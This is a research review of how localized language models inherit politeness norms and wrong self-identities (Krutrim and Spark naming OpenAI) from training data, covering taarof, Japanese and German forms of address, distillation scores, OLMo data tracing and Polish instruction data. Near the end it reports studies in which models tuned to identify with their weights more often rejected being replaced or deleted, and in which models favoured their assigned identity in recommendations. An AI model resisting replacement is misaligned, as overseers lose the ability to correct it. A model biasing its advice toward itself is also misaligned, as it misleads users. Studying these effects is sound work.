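The best-known theory of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its central idea, "face", as the social self-image that people want to maintain. Requests, criticism and refusals threaten face, so speakers soften them. Positive politeness does this through warmth and approval, as in "Great question!" Negative politeness does it by avoiding imposition, as in "You may want to consider". Speakers can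 also be blunt and use neither.

Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal, but critics find it Anglo-centric because it starts with an individual who chooses tactics to protect personal freedom and self-image. In the late 1980s, the linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that it does not fit Japanese. Saying "Today is Saturday" threatens nobody's freedom or self-image, but a Japanese speaker still has to choose a plain, polite or very formal verb form. The choice depends on the speaker's relationship with the listener, which the speaker is expected to recognize. A model could therefore learn every English softening phrase and still use the wrong verb form in Japanese.

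Mehta and colleagues' own experiment is also evidence against a single standard of courtesy. They varied the tone of users' requests to five models and graded the answers. Courteous or direct requests got the best answers in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. The experiment shows how models respond to users' tone, which may differ from how users want a model to speak.

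Mehta and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and Hawkins in which models relied on hedging and indirectness even where English speakers preferred warmth. A localized model trained on a chatbot's answers may therefore pick up manners that are unusual even in English.

### Persian taarof

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in Iran in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." An American might thank the driver and leave, but an Iranian passenger is expected to insist on paying. Guests turn down food before accepting it, and people play down compliments.

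In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. About 70% called for taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness. It would have been out of place in the rest, such as when an employee offers the boss a special tea from home. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each answer met an expectation that the researchers had written from academic sources, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

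| Who answered | Right when taarof was expected | Right when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The researchers also ran Llama 3's answers through Polite Guard, Intel's automatic politeness classifier. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were culturally appropriate, so at least 42.8% were polite by the classifier's standard but wrong by Iranian norms. For example, when a coworker offered to share lunch, Llama 3 thanked the coworker warmly and accepted at once. A developer who filtered Persian training data with such a classifier would keep that answer.

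Those results come from scenarios written in English. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 improved by 32 to 33 points, and DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6%. Llama 3 gained 12.8 points and Dorna 11.0. The 41.7% figure therefore overstates how often a model would fail Iranians who write in Persian, though Llama 3 would still fail them almost half the time.

Dorna is the localized model in the group, but its Persian tuning brought little benefit. It scored 40.7% in English, compared with Llama 3's 41.7%, and was also slightly behind in Persian. It beat Llama 3 only when the English scenarios no longer mentioned Iran, by about 36% to 30%, based on the reported changes. Tuning on Persian text may have made the model slightly more likely to default to Iranian manners without teaching it much about taarof.

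Training aimed at taarof worked much better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues assembled 532 examples, tuned Llama 3 in two ways, and tested it on 105 held-out scenarios.

| Method | Right when taarof was expected | Right when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Preference optimization brought the model close to native speakers without making it use taarof everywhere. The test somewhat favors the trained models because GPT-4 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results. Without additional training, 12 examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on taarof-expected scenarios to 57.6%, so the model had evidently learned more about taarof than its ordinary answers showed.

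Models sometimes gave the right answer for a bad reason. GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying for a meal, but its explanation was that men customarily pay, although taarof in that scenario applied to men and women alike.

The study did not cover assistants that praise the user's question. "Great question!" is easy to translate into Persian or Japanese, and the result would pass a fluency check. But in Iran it is polite to play down a compliment, and in Japan praising a superior can sound presumptuous because it implies a right to judge them. Users in either country might find the opening odder than Americans do.

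### English emails in Japanese

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) examines how translation affects politeness in workplace emails. American employees wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each into Japanese with three prompts. The first asked only for a translation, the second added that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette.

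With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added the respectful suffix "-san" or "-sama", although Japanese etiquette calls for a surname and job title. It switched to surnames when the prompt identified the reader, and added job titles when the prompt explained the custom. The plain translations also kept the American habit of thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing, but translations from the other two prompts did not.

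Some adjustments needed no explanation in the prompt. Wording centered on the writer appeared 19 times in the English emails and never in the plain translations, since Japanese normally omits "I". Directness, by contrast, hardly changed with any prompt, so a model can evidently adapt the grammar while keeping the American way of making a request.

Fifty native speakers then imagined themselves as the supervisor and rated the emails for politeness, directness and formality. On a scale of 1 to 7, the plain translations averaged 5.52, those with a named audience 5.72 and those with etiquette instructions 5.83. The last two scored significantly higher than the first but did not differ significantly from each other. Even the plain translations scored fairly well, so most readers seem to have considered the American traces a minor fault.

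The plain prompt is the condition most relevant to instruction data, because someone translating 50,000 examples seldom describes the people in each one. An English email signed "Anna" also lacks the surname that a Japanese version needs, so the translator has to invent one or leave the wrong form of address in the training answer.

### Instruction data or pretraining

None of these experiments shows that a politeness error comes from instruction data rather than pretraining. Tenzer and colleagues studied translations but did not train a model on them. Jeong and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways. Gohari Sadr and colleagues showed that new examples can teach models taarof, but examples can correct a habit whatever its cause. Dorna's weakness could come from Meta's assistant, from Dorna's own Persian training data, or from the small amount of Persian in Llama 3's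 pretraining.

A Persian prompt, a dozen examples and a mention of the Japanese supervisor each improved politeness without changing the model's parameters. Pretraining had therefore supplied at least part of the necessary knowledge, but the model did not use it by default. That default could have come from instruction tuning or from the large share of English in pretraining.

To separate the effects of pretraining text and instruction data, researchers could vary both in German. They would continue pretraining one copy of a base model on text that Germans wrote, and another copy on the same text translated into English and back. English does not distinguish familiar "du" from formal "Sie", so whoever translated the text back into German would have to guess which to use. The researchers would then tune one version of each copy on native instruction data and another on a round-trip translation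 of that data, which would give them four assistants trained on the same subjects.

The test would use pairs of situations that differ only in the relationship, such as a pupil writing to a teacher and the teacher writing back. An assistant that always used "Sie" would get half of them wrong. If errors rose with round-trip instruction data after either kind of pretraining, that data would be responsible. If they rose only with round-trip pretraining, the pretraining would be responsible. Another version of the round-trip data, with only the original forms of address restored, would show whether the errors came from changes to those forms or from other damage done by translation.

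Counting the errors would be fairly easy. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) gives rules a program can use to sort German, Spanish, Italian and Russian sentences by their pronouns and verb forms.

An easier first test is possible in French. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two assistants tuned from the same base model, one only on instructions that people produced and the other partly on instructions that ChatGPT wrote. Anyone could give both assistants the same requests and count "tu" and "vous" in the replies. A difference would suggest that the instruction data affects the form of address, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's text, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

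### Which manners users want

Speakers of the same language do not all agree on what is polite. In scenarios that called for taarof, 81.8% of native Persian speakers' answers followed the norm that the researchers had taken from the literature.

Preferences for longer replies vary too. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) compared three ways of drafting replies to messages: answering directly, adding a general reminder about relationship and tone, and first checking whether an important fact was missing. Nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers ranked matched replies in their own languages. The two groups had the same favorite in five of ten scenarios, compared with about three expected by chance. They tended to agree on how a reply should handle facts and commitments, but differ on brevity and how much to explain.

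The Chinese speakers clearly preferred the method that checked for missing facts, while the Japanese speakers showed no significant preference. With only three Japanese participants, this is weak evidence of a national difference, but it is still a reason not to treat one annotator's preferences as the standard for a whole country.

Users may also want different manners from a machine than from a person. In the taarof scenarios, the models played friends, guests and employees. An Iranian who asks an assistant to check a train time may not want ritual deference first, and some users prefer a neutral register that doesn't imitate a human relationship.

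A neutral register is easier to achieve in some languages than in others. A German assistant can often avoid "du" and "Sie" with an impersonal phrase, such as "Das Formular lässt sich online ausfüllen" ("The form can be completed online"). A Korean assistant has to end each full sentence in some speech style, so even a builder who wants a neutral voice has to decide how formal it should be. Jeong and colleagues describe *haeyo* as a frequent default for AI assistants and *hapsyo* as better suited to safety alerts.

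## Localized models that say they are ChatGPT

In February 2024, the Indian company Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public for testing, and users asked who had made it. It told one user, "I am an artificial intelligence created by OpenAI," according to *'I'm created by OpenAI,' says AI bot unveiled by Ola's Bhavish* (Hiral, 2024). Benzinga reported that the chatbot called itself OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in other screenshots, and that some users suspected it was ChatGPT with a new design.

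This was awkward for Krutrim's founder, Bhavish Aggarwal. Analytics India Magazine reported that at the launch in December 2023, he had said Krutrim was not "just a wrapper on some existing API". A wrapper passes users' questions to another company's model and displays the answers.

Krutrim gave a different explanation, blaming "a data leakage issue" in one of the open-source datasets it had used for fine-tuning. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola’s Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* quotes this from the company's reply to a developer who had suggested replacing OpenAI's name in the training data. Presumably the dataset contained answers in which ChatGPT named OpenAI as its maker, and Krutrim's model learned to repeat them.

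Parts of the company's later technical paper, *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), support this account. The paper describes training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, with a new tokenizer for English and Indian languages. It also reports much better results than GPT-3.5 on several Indian-language tests, including a Bengali sentiment test on which Krutrim was right 95% of the time and GPT-3.5 50%. A wrapper around GPT-3.5 would have scored about the same as GPT-3.5. However, these are the company's own tests, and the model may not be the version that users tried in February 2024.

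The paper lists "Chat Bot Self-Identification" among the tasks in instruction tuning, so the builders tried to teach the model to identify itself correctly. But they do not name their instruction datasets, so outsiders cannot search them for mentions of OpenAI.

The problem reportedly returned about a year later. Telecom Live's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* describes the chatbot as naming OpenAI again, just after China's DeepSeek had gone viral. Candid.Technology's *Is Krutrim good enough to lead India into the AI age?* reports that the chatbot told one user, Chirag Gupta, that a team of developers at OpenAI had built it. We can't tell from a single reply how often this happened, or whether the company's first repair had failed or a newer version had learned the name again.

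Similar cases have occurred in China. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes how Spark, a model from the speech-recognition company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to OpenAI's website for programmers. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used datasets that contained OpenAI links. ByteDance's Seed also identified itself as GPT.

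Google's Gemini-Pro made the reverse mistake. When users asked it in Chinese which model it was, it identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

### Five ways to learn the wrong name

A localized model can call itself ChatGPT for several reasons, which lead to different predictions, although a wrong name seems to identify its source more directly than a stiff phrase or a needless refusal does.

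| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The teacher's answers contain its name | The wrong name appears after instruction tuning, matches the teacher, and goes away if the builder retrains without those answers |
| Assistants in the pretraining text are usually ChatGPT | The base model gives the name too, and the name depends on which assistants people were writing about when the text was collected |
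| The builder reused another model's weights | The model gives the name that the original model gave, and shares its architecture |
| The product is a wrapper | The answers match the other company's model on every subject |
| A hidden system prompt contains the name | The same weights give a different name without the prompt |

Many public instruction sets contain ChatGPT's answers, so a localized model that says it is ChatGPT may have learned to do so from its training data. The best test is to retrain the model with the name removed from the data, though this could miss part of the effect, because a student model can also pick up its teacher's assigned identity from text that never mentions the name.

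The second cause is pretraining text, which can have this effect without distillation. A base model learns from the web how conversations with AI assistants usually go, and since late 2022 the assistant in them has often been ChatGPT. If instruction tuning teaches the model to act as an assistant without specifying which one, the most familiar name is a reasonable prediction. A commenter on *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an online survey of such mistakes, says that some models with pretraining text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa. The commenter gives no data, but the claim fits this explanation because Siri and Alexa were the familiar assistants at the time.

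Reused weights are a less likely explanation when a localized model says it is ChatGPT. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so a localizer can't have built on them. A model built on Meta's or Alibaba's weights would more likely call itself Llama or Qwen. But if the open-weight model had already learned to call itself ChatGPT, the localized version could inherit that mistake.

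A model's architecture is better evidence of reuse than the name it gives in its answers. Li and colleagues cite a developer who noticed that the Chinese model Yi-34B had the architecture of Meta's LLaMA, with two blocks of parameters renamed. They count this as a case of mistaken identity, although it does not involve the model's answers about itself.

A system prompt is text that a service places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It often tells the model its name, so it is more likely to hide a mistaken identity than to cause one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used without a system prompt, both answered that they were Claude 2.0 when asked questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" Because the question assumes that the model is Claude, this shows how easily the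 models accept a suggested name, not which name they would give on their own.

### How often models give a wrong name

For *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, the author had Claude ask 102 models questions such as "Who are you?" in English and Chinese. According to the introduction, 36 of them identified themselves as a different model at least once. The results section gives the number as 38, which fits its count of 64 models that were always correct.

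A larger sweep in 2026 covered 190 models in eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each model answered eight short questions five times in each language, for a total of 320 answers. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, so a small number of models made most of the mistakes.

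The share of models that err "at least once" depends heavily on how often each one has to answer. If a model gives a wrong name with probability p, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name in n answers is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers has a 15% chance of making the list with the earlier sweep's 56 requests per model, and a 62% chance with 320 answers. The rise from about 37% of models to 60% is therefore no evidence that the problem grew. The earlier sweep also counted names that appeared only in a model's written reasoning, which the later one did not.

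Neither sweep used a system prompt, and both left out services that appeared to add a hidden one. The earlier sweep excluded 25 models for this reason. The larger sweep checked for hidden prompts by sending a single-token message, such as "hi". If the service reported more than about ten tokens, it had probably added other text to the message.

Models gave the fewest wrong names in English and the most in Japanese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. The most likely reason is that developers teach a model its name mainly in their own language and in English, and this training transfers imperfectly to other languages. Claude Opus 4.8, from an American developer, similarly gave wrong names only in Chinese.

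The explanation does not fit every model, however. In the earlier sweep, several Qwen models made their only mistakes in Chinese.

These results matter for localized models even though the sweeps mostly covered global ones. A builder who starts from an assistant version of Qwen2.5, as ABEJA and ELYZA did in Japan, may release an assistant that gives the right name in Chinese or English but a wrong one in its users' language. The builder's own instruction data could correct the mistake, leave it unchanged or introduce another name.

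### What a consistent mistake suggests

The larger sweep also recorded whether a model gave the same wrong name each time. When three versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95% to 100% of cases. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it gave more than a dozen different ones, and the most common accounted for less than half of its wrong answers.

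If a model gives different assistants' names when asked what it is, this suggests that it has learned to answer as an assistant but not as a particular one. A consistent name is better evidence of where the training data came from, especially if pretraining text would make another name more likely. Claude is less famous than ChatGPT, so a model that always calls itself Claude was probably trained on a lot of text by Claude. The name ChatGPT is weaker evidence because a model could have learned it from a teacher model or from the web.

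Most wrong names in the larger sweep were ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* (2026), which tests models with adversarial questions, similarly found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' models are the most discussed and also among the most widely used teachers, so counting names cannot show whether a wrong name comes from text about these models or from training on their outputs.

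A model can frequently claim to be another specific model without having been distilled from it. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 once said that it was ChatGPT and another time that DeepSeek had developed it. If a wrong name proved distillation, Anthropic would have to have trained Claude on answers from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A simpler explanation is that assistants in Chinese web text are often DeepSeek.

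Leading questions make models' answers about their identity less reliable. In a separate part of the larger sweep, models were asked "Are you Qwen?" and the same question with other names, including three invented ones as a control. They accepted Qwen most widely, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. If a new national chatbot says yes when a journalist asks "Are you ChatGPT?", that is therefore weak evidence of its origin.

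The service that runs a model may also affect its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own, although neither service appeared to add a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant difference between the two.

### Tracing self-descriptions in OLMo's training data

Krutrim's explanation would be easy to check if its training data were public. The training data is public for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in the United States. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of the full training data for OLMo 2, along with thousands of checkpoints saved during training. OLMo is also a good test case because its assistant versions gave a consistent wrong name, ChatGPT, in the larger sweep.

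Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used these releases to find out where statements such as "As an AI language model, I do not have feelings" come from. The table shows how often several phrases occur per billion tokens. The Pile is a pretraining collection from before chatbot transcripts were common, and Dolma is the source of OLMo's pretraining text. The last row is an ordinary phrase for comparison.

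| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I am a language model | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst found that a small OLMo 2 model learned this way of speaking mainly from instruction tuning. In open-ended text, the base version referred to itself as an AI 1.8% of the time, even after 4 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, the figure was 31.1%. Šekrst had expected the model to learn it from the pretraining text, since Dolma dates from the era of chatbots.

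The total number of occurrences does not explain the difference. At Dolma's rate, 4 trillion tokens would contain "as an AI language model" about 1,100 times, compared with about 1,700 times in the instruction data. But the pretraining occurrences are scattered among texts on every subject, while those in the instruction data are in the assistant's own answers, so instruction tuning trains the model to speak this way as the assistant.

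The format of the conversation matters for the same reason. When Šekrst left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the tuned model's references to itself as an AI fell from 31.1% to 7.1%. A developer who checks a model's identity without the chat format that users will get could easily miss a mistake.

These counts cover stock phrases, not the name ChatGPT. "As an AI language model" is rare on the web, while ChatGPT has been a common topic there since its release. OLMo could therefore have learned to speak as an AI from its instruction data and taken the name from its pretraining text. Testing this would require counting statements such as "I am ChatGPT" in both datasets and noting how many are in an assistant's answer.

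*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that can do part of this work. It finds passages in an OLMo answer that appear word for word in the training data. The Decoder describes an example in which the system traced a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, to examples used in fine-tuning. Giving a false name is a similar error, because a model can learn its name and its cutoff only from text.

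Ai2's researchers told GeekWire that a match found by the tool does not establish a direct causal link between a document and an answer. The sentence "I was developed by OpenAI" might appear in both the pretraining and the instruction data, and the tool would not show which copy influenced the answer. Only retraining the model without one of them would show that.

A small share of the training data may be enough to teach a model who made it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, whose recipe OLMo 2's instruction tuning follows. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts concern its identity. Tülu 3 learned from them that Ai2 had made it, but it also sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models, including Claude.

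If 220 examples can teach a model who made it, a few hundred overlooked ChatGPT answers could plausibly teach a localized model the wrong maker, which is all that Krutrim's account requires. The Tülu example also suggests that the model learns a loose association between questions about AI developers and one company's name, which would explain why such mistakes spread beyond the exact questions in the training data.

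### The argument for hallucination

Li and colleagues tested 27 models, most of them Chinese, and reached a different conclusion. They collected identity questions from the internet and had language models rewrite them, which gave 77 questions. Seven models, or 26%, made at least one mistake about their identity. Spark, which had caused the earlier controversy, now answered correctly every time.

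The most common mistake was naming the wrong creator, at 63% of cases, while outright claims to be another model had almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that developers had fixed the best-known problem. A model may therefore give its own brand name correctly but still say OpenAI developed it, so tests should cover both the model's name and its developer.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared how often the models used different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in answers to the same questions. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of part of speech i in the answers of two models, the distance between them is

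d = √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²)

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. The models that misidentified themselves were much further from the models they named, so Li and colleagues concluded that the misidentified models were not copies and that their mistakes were hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up.

The distance is reasonable evidence that these models were not wrappers. It is weaker evidence against reused weights, since further training can greatly change a model's style. It provides almost no evidence about whether they were trained on another model's answers. If 300 of a model's 500,000 training answers came from ChatGPT and mentioned OpenAI, they could teach the model to say wrongly that OpenAI made it, while barely changing how often it uses nouns and verbs.

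The researchers also assume that developers act in good faith and do not secretly use another company's API, so their results cannot count as evidence for that assumption. The measure was unstable too, since some pairs of models from different companies looked alike on one set of questions and quite different on another.

A model that hallucinates its maker must still have learned the name "OpenAI" in training. Li and colleagues seem to accept this, since they advise developers to remove conflicting identity references from training data. Their explanation and iFlytek's may well describe the same event.

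They also found no mistakes in four fine-tuned models and recommend better fine-tuning as a remedy. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. All four were versions of Llama 2, and even if they were as error-prone as the other 23 models, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them made a mistake. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since two proprietary models made mistakes according to the text, but three did according to a table.

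### Measuring distillation from names and style

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model had learned from other models' outputs. One of their two scores is the share of adversarial questions on which a model contradicts its real identity. The other is a rating from 1 to 5 of how closely its answers resemble GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

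On the identity score, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest number of suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao had almost none. On the similarity score, Qwen-Max reached 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o itself. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, at 3.63. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

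The identity score depends strongly on what counts as a mistake. DeepSeek-V3's responses identified it as another known model in 25% of attempts. The figure was 7% when Lee and colleagues counted only cases in which the question contained no identity-related words. The wording of the questions may therefore have prompted most of the false identifications.

The comparison between base models and assistants raises a bigger problem. The table shows how often each version claimed to be another known model.

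| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the base models are more distilled, but the table is better read as evidence that wrong names can come from pretraining and that instruction tuning usually suppresses them. A base model has not yet learned a name of its own, so when it continues a conversation with an AI assistant, it often supplies the name of a famous one.

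Qwen2.5's assistants almost never claimed to be another model in this test, but they often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish in the larger sweep. A localizer who starts from the base version of Qwen2.5 and adds no examples about identity might get a model that makes such claims in any language, as the base model does.

The similarity score rose steadily when the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, which gives the measure some support. On one set of questions, the score went from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Training on another model's answers evidently raises the score, but a high score does not necessarily result from such training. Two good assistants may resemble each other for many other reasons, including similar human preferences about what an answer should look like.

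The same difficulty applies to accusations of distillation. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, an adviser to President Trump said it had probably learned from ChatGPT. Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* reports that DeepSeek's papers describe its use of distillation and of open models from Meta and Alibaba, but mention OpenAI's models only for comparison. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell University, thought it likely that DeepSeek had distilled other models but expected this to be hard to prove. DeepSeek V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, which could result from distillation or from pretraining on web text.

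In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, Anthropic claimed that about 24,000 accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges. Account and request records, if accurate, are much stronger evidence of distillation than the name a model uses for itself. Kimi's outputs consistently identify it as Claude, which fits the accusation against Moonshot but could not prove it.

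Many builders of localized models name their teacher model, which makes possible a cleaner test of where the ChatGPT name comes from. The Estonian assistant Llammas learned from GPT-3.5's answers, and its base model, Llama 2, was pretrained almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT's release. If Llammas calls itself ChatGPT in Estonian, the name probably came from the Estonian web text added later or from the instruction data, and searching both could narrow down the source further.

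### Whether the name changes behavior

A false name may influence what a model does. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji tested for this in 72 experiments with eight models. In the basic task, a model received a list of good words, such as "peace", and bad words, such as "war", and had to put one of two AI names next to each. The score is the share of words it assigned in its own favor, so 0.5 means no preference.

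| How GPT-4o received its identity | Preference for GPT over Claude |
|---|---|
| Public website | 0.90 |
| API, no system prompt | 0.51 |
| API, told that it was ChatGPT | 0.91 |
| API, told that it was Claude | 0.004 |

GPT-4o preferred whichever model it had been told it was. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but when it was told it was GPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT nearly disappeared instead of reversing. The effect appeared even with an invented model called Kingo. Lehr and colleagues also found that models favored job candidates and proposals for AI technology connected to their assigned identity.

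The researchers checked whether the name alone caused the preference for GPT. A prompt saying "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce that preference, and often produced the opposite. Telling the models to be neutral did not remove Gemini's bias.

A localized assistant that identifies itself as ChatGPT might therefore favor OpenAI when a user asks which AI service to buy, which would work against a project meant to reduce dependence on American companies. But Lehr and colleagues assigned the identity in a prompt, and a name learned in training may have a weaker influence. Their result also suggests that a system prompt with the correct name would shift the preference, at least while the prompt is in use.

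Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested identities that models learned in training. They tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that explained what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

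The descriptions nevertheless changed the models' choices, although the training did not make the models resist change in general. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to identify with their model family rejected ending that family 27 percentage points more often, but became more willing to accept every other change.

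Hao and Ho varied what "I" refers to but not the model's brand name, so their study does not show that a model calling itself ChatGPT will act like ChatGPT. It does show that plain statements about a model's identity can affect decisions that do not appear in the training data. A direct test of the name's effect would be to tune two copies of a localized model on data that is identical except for the name, using ChatGPT in one set and the correct name in the other, and compare their recommendations and refusals. If the copies differed only in how they described themselves, that would suggest the wrong name does not affect those behaviors.

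A user who believes that OpenAI runs an Indian chatbot may look up the wrong privacy policy, and a programmer who follows Spark's link to OpenAI will read instructions for the wrong product. In a survey of 208 people by Li and colleagues, 49% said they would be disappointed with a company whose model misidentified itself, and 30% thought plagiarism was the most likely cause.

The respondents also said whether they would keep using a model for various tasks after such a mistake. When it gave another model's name as its own, total intended uses fell by 36%, compared with 14% after it made an error in comparing two numbers and 28% after it gave inconsistent answers. The questions about the other two faults were worded differently, so the comparison is rough. The number of people willing to use the model for education fell the most, from 113 to 43, but the number for entertainment rose from 65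 to 72.

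## Ways to limit what is inherited

Builders of localized models have tried to limit inherited behavior by paying native speakers to write the data, training the model on its own answers, and filtering the translated and distilled data they use. Few of them trained a comparison model without the measure they chose, so it is often unclear how much it helped.

### Human-written data in Poland and the Netherlands

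Poland's PLLuM project hired people to write nearly half of its instruction data. Pęzik and colleagues break down the training set as follows.

| Origin | Examples | Share | How the team made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 38,106 | 49% | Annotators wrote new examples or adapted existing ones |
| Converted | 33,789 | 44% | Templates turned existing Polish datasets into requests and answers |
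| Synthetic | 5,679 | 7% | Open-weight models wrote them |

The converted examples are easy to produce but repetitive. A film database, for instance, yields many questions about when an actor was born. The team normally took no more than 1,000 examples from each source so that the model would keep its conversational range.

More than 50 annotators worked on the set under employment contracts. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and those who wrote technical examples had degrees in computer science. New annotators trained for four weeks, and a senior colleague with a doctorate reviewed every instruction. Annotators had guidelines to avoid literal translations, find Polish equivalents for English discourse markers, and replace foreign people and places with Polish ones.

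Annotators created some of this text by translating nearly 6,500 English examples from public datasets into Polish and rewriting them. For some of the dialogues, they chatted with early PLLuM models and corrected the replies.

The project's main evidence for having people write the training examples is its experience with emails. GPT-4 followed English email conventions, and fewer than 100 good examples taught PLLuM's models the Polish ones. Continued pretraining had not taught the models these conventions, because the Polish emails in the web text were inconsistent. But Pęzik and colleagues give no error counts, and they did not train a second model on synthetic emails for comparison. A hundred GPT-4 emails corrected by a Polish editor might have worked just as well.

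They did measure knowledge of Polish language and culture, using 600 questions on subjects such as history, grammar and vocabulary. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Underlying model | Developer's own assistant | Base model with PLLuM instructions | With Polish pretraining as well | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.0 | 22.3 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.3 | 32.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
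| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 24.7 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 38.7 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

Without Polish pretraining, three of the four models trained on PLLuM's instructions scored lower than the developer's own assistant. Nearly all of the improvement came from the pretraining. The test measures what a model knows, not whether its prose sounds Polish. No version combined Polish pretraining with translated instructions, so the project's case for human-written data rests on experience rather than a measured benefit. Controlled comparisons elsewhere include Chen and colleagues' tests of native against translated data and the Japanese experiments with locally written safety examples.

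Preference optimization also partly undid the email fix. Annotators mostly ranked answers written by open-weight models that had learned mainly from English, and some of the English punctuation that instruction tuning had removed came back. A builder who cleans the instruction data but takes the candidate answers for preference optimization from other models can lose part of the benefit, so the finished model needs checking too.

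Native speakers can also review translations instead of writing from scratch. The PLLuM team machine-translated English preference data and used Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+ to correct it. Kocoń and colleagues report that only about 5% of the examples passed human review, because meanings had shifted or the language was still unnatural. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models wrote more naturally when they were trained on translations polished with GPT-4. But PLLuM's result suggests that a polished translation can still fall well short of what a strict native reader would accept.

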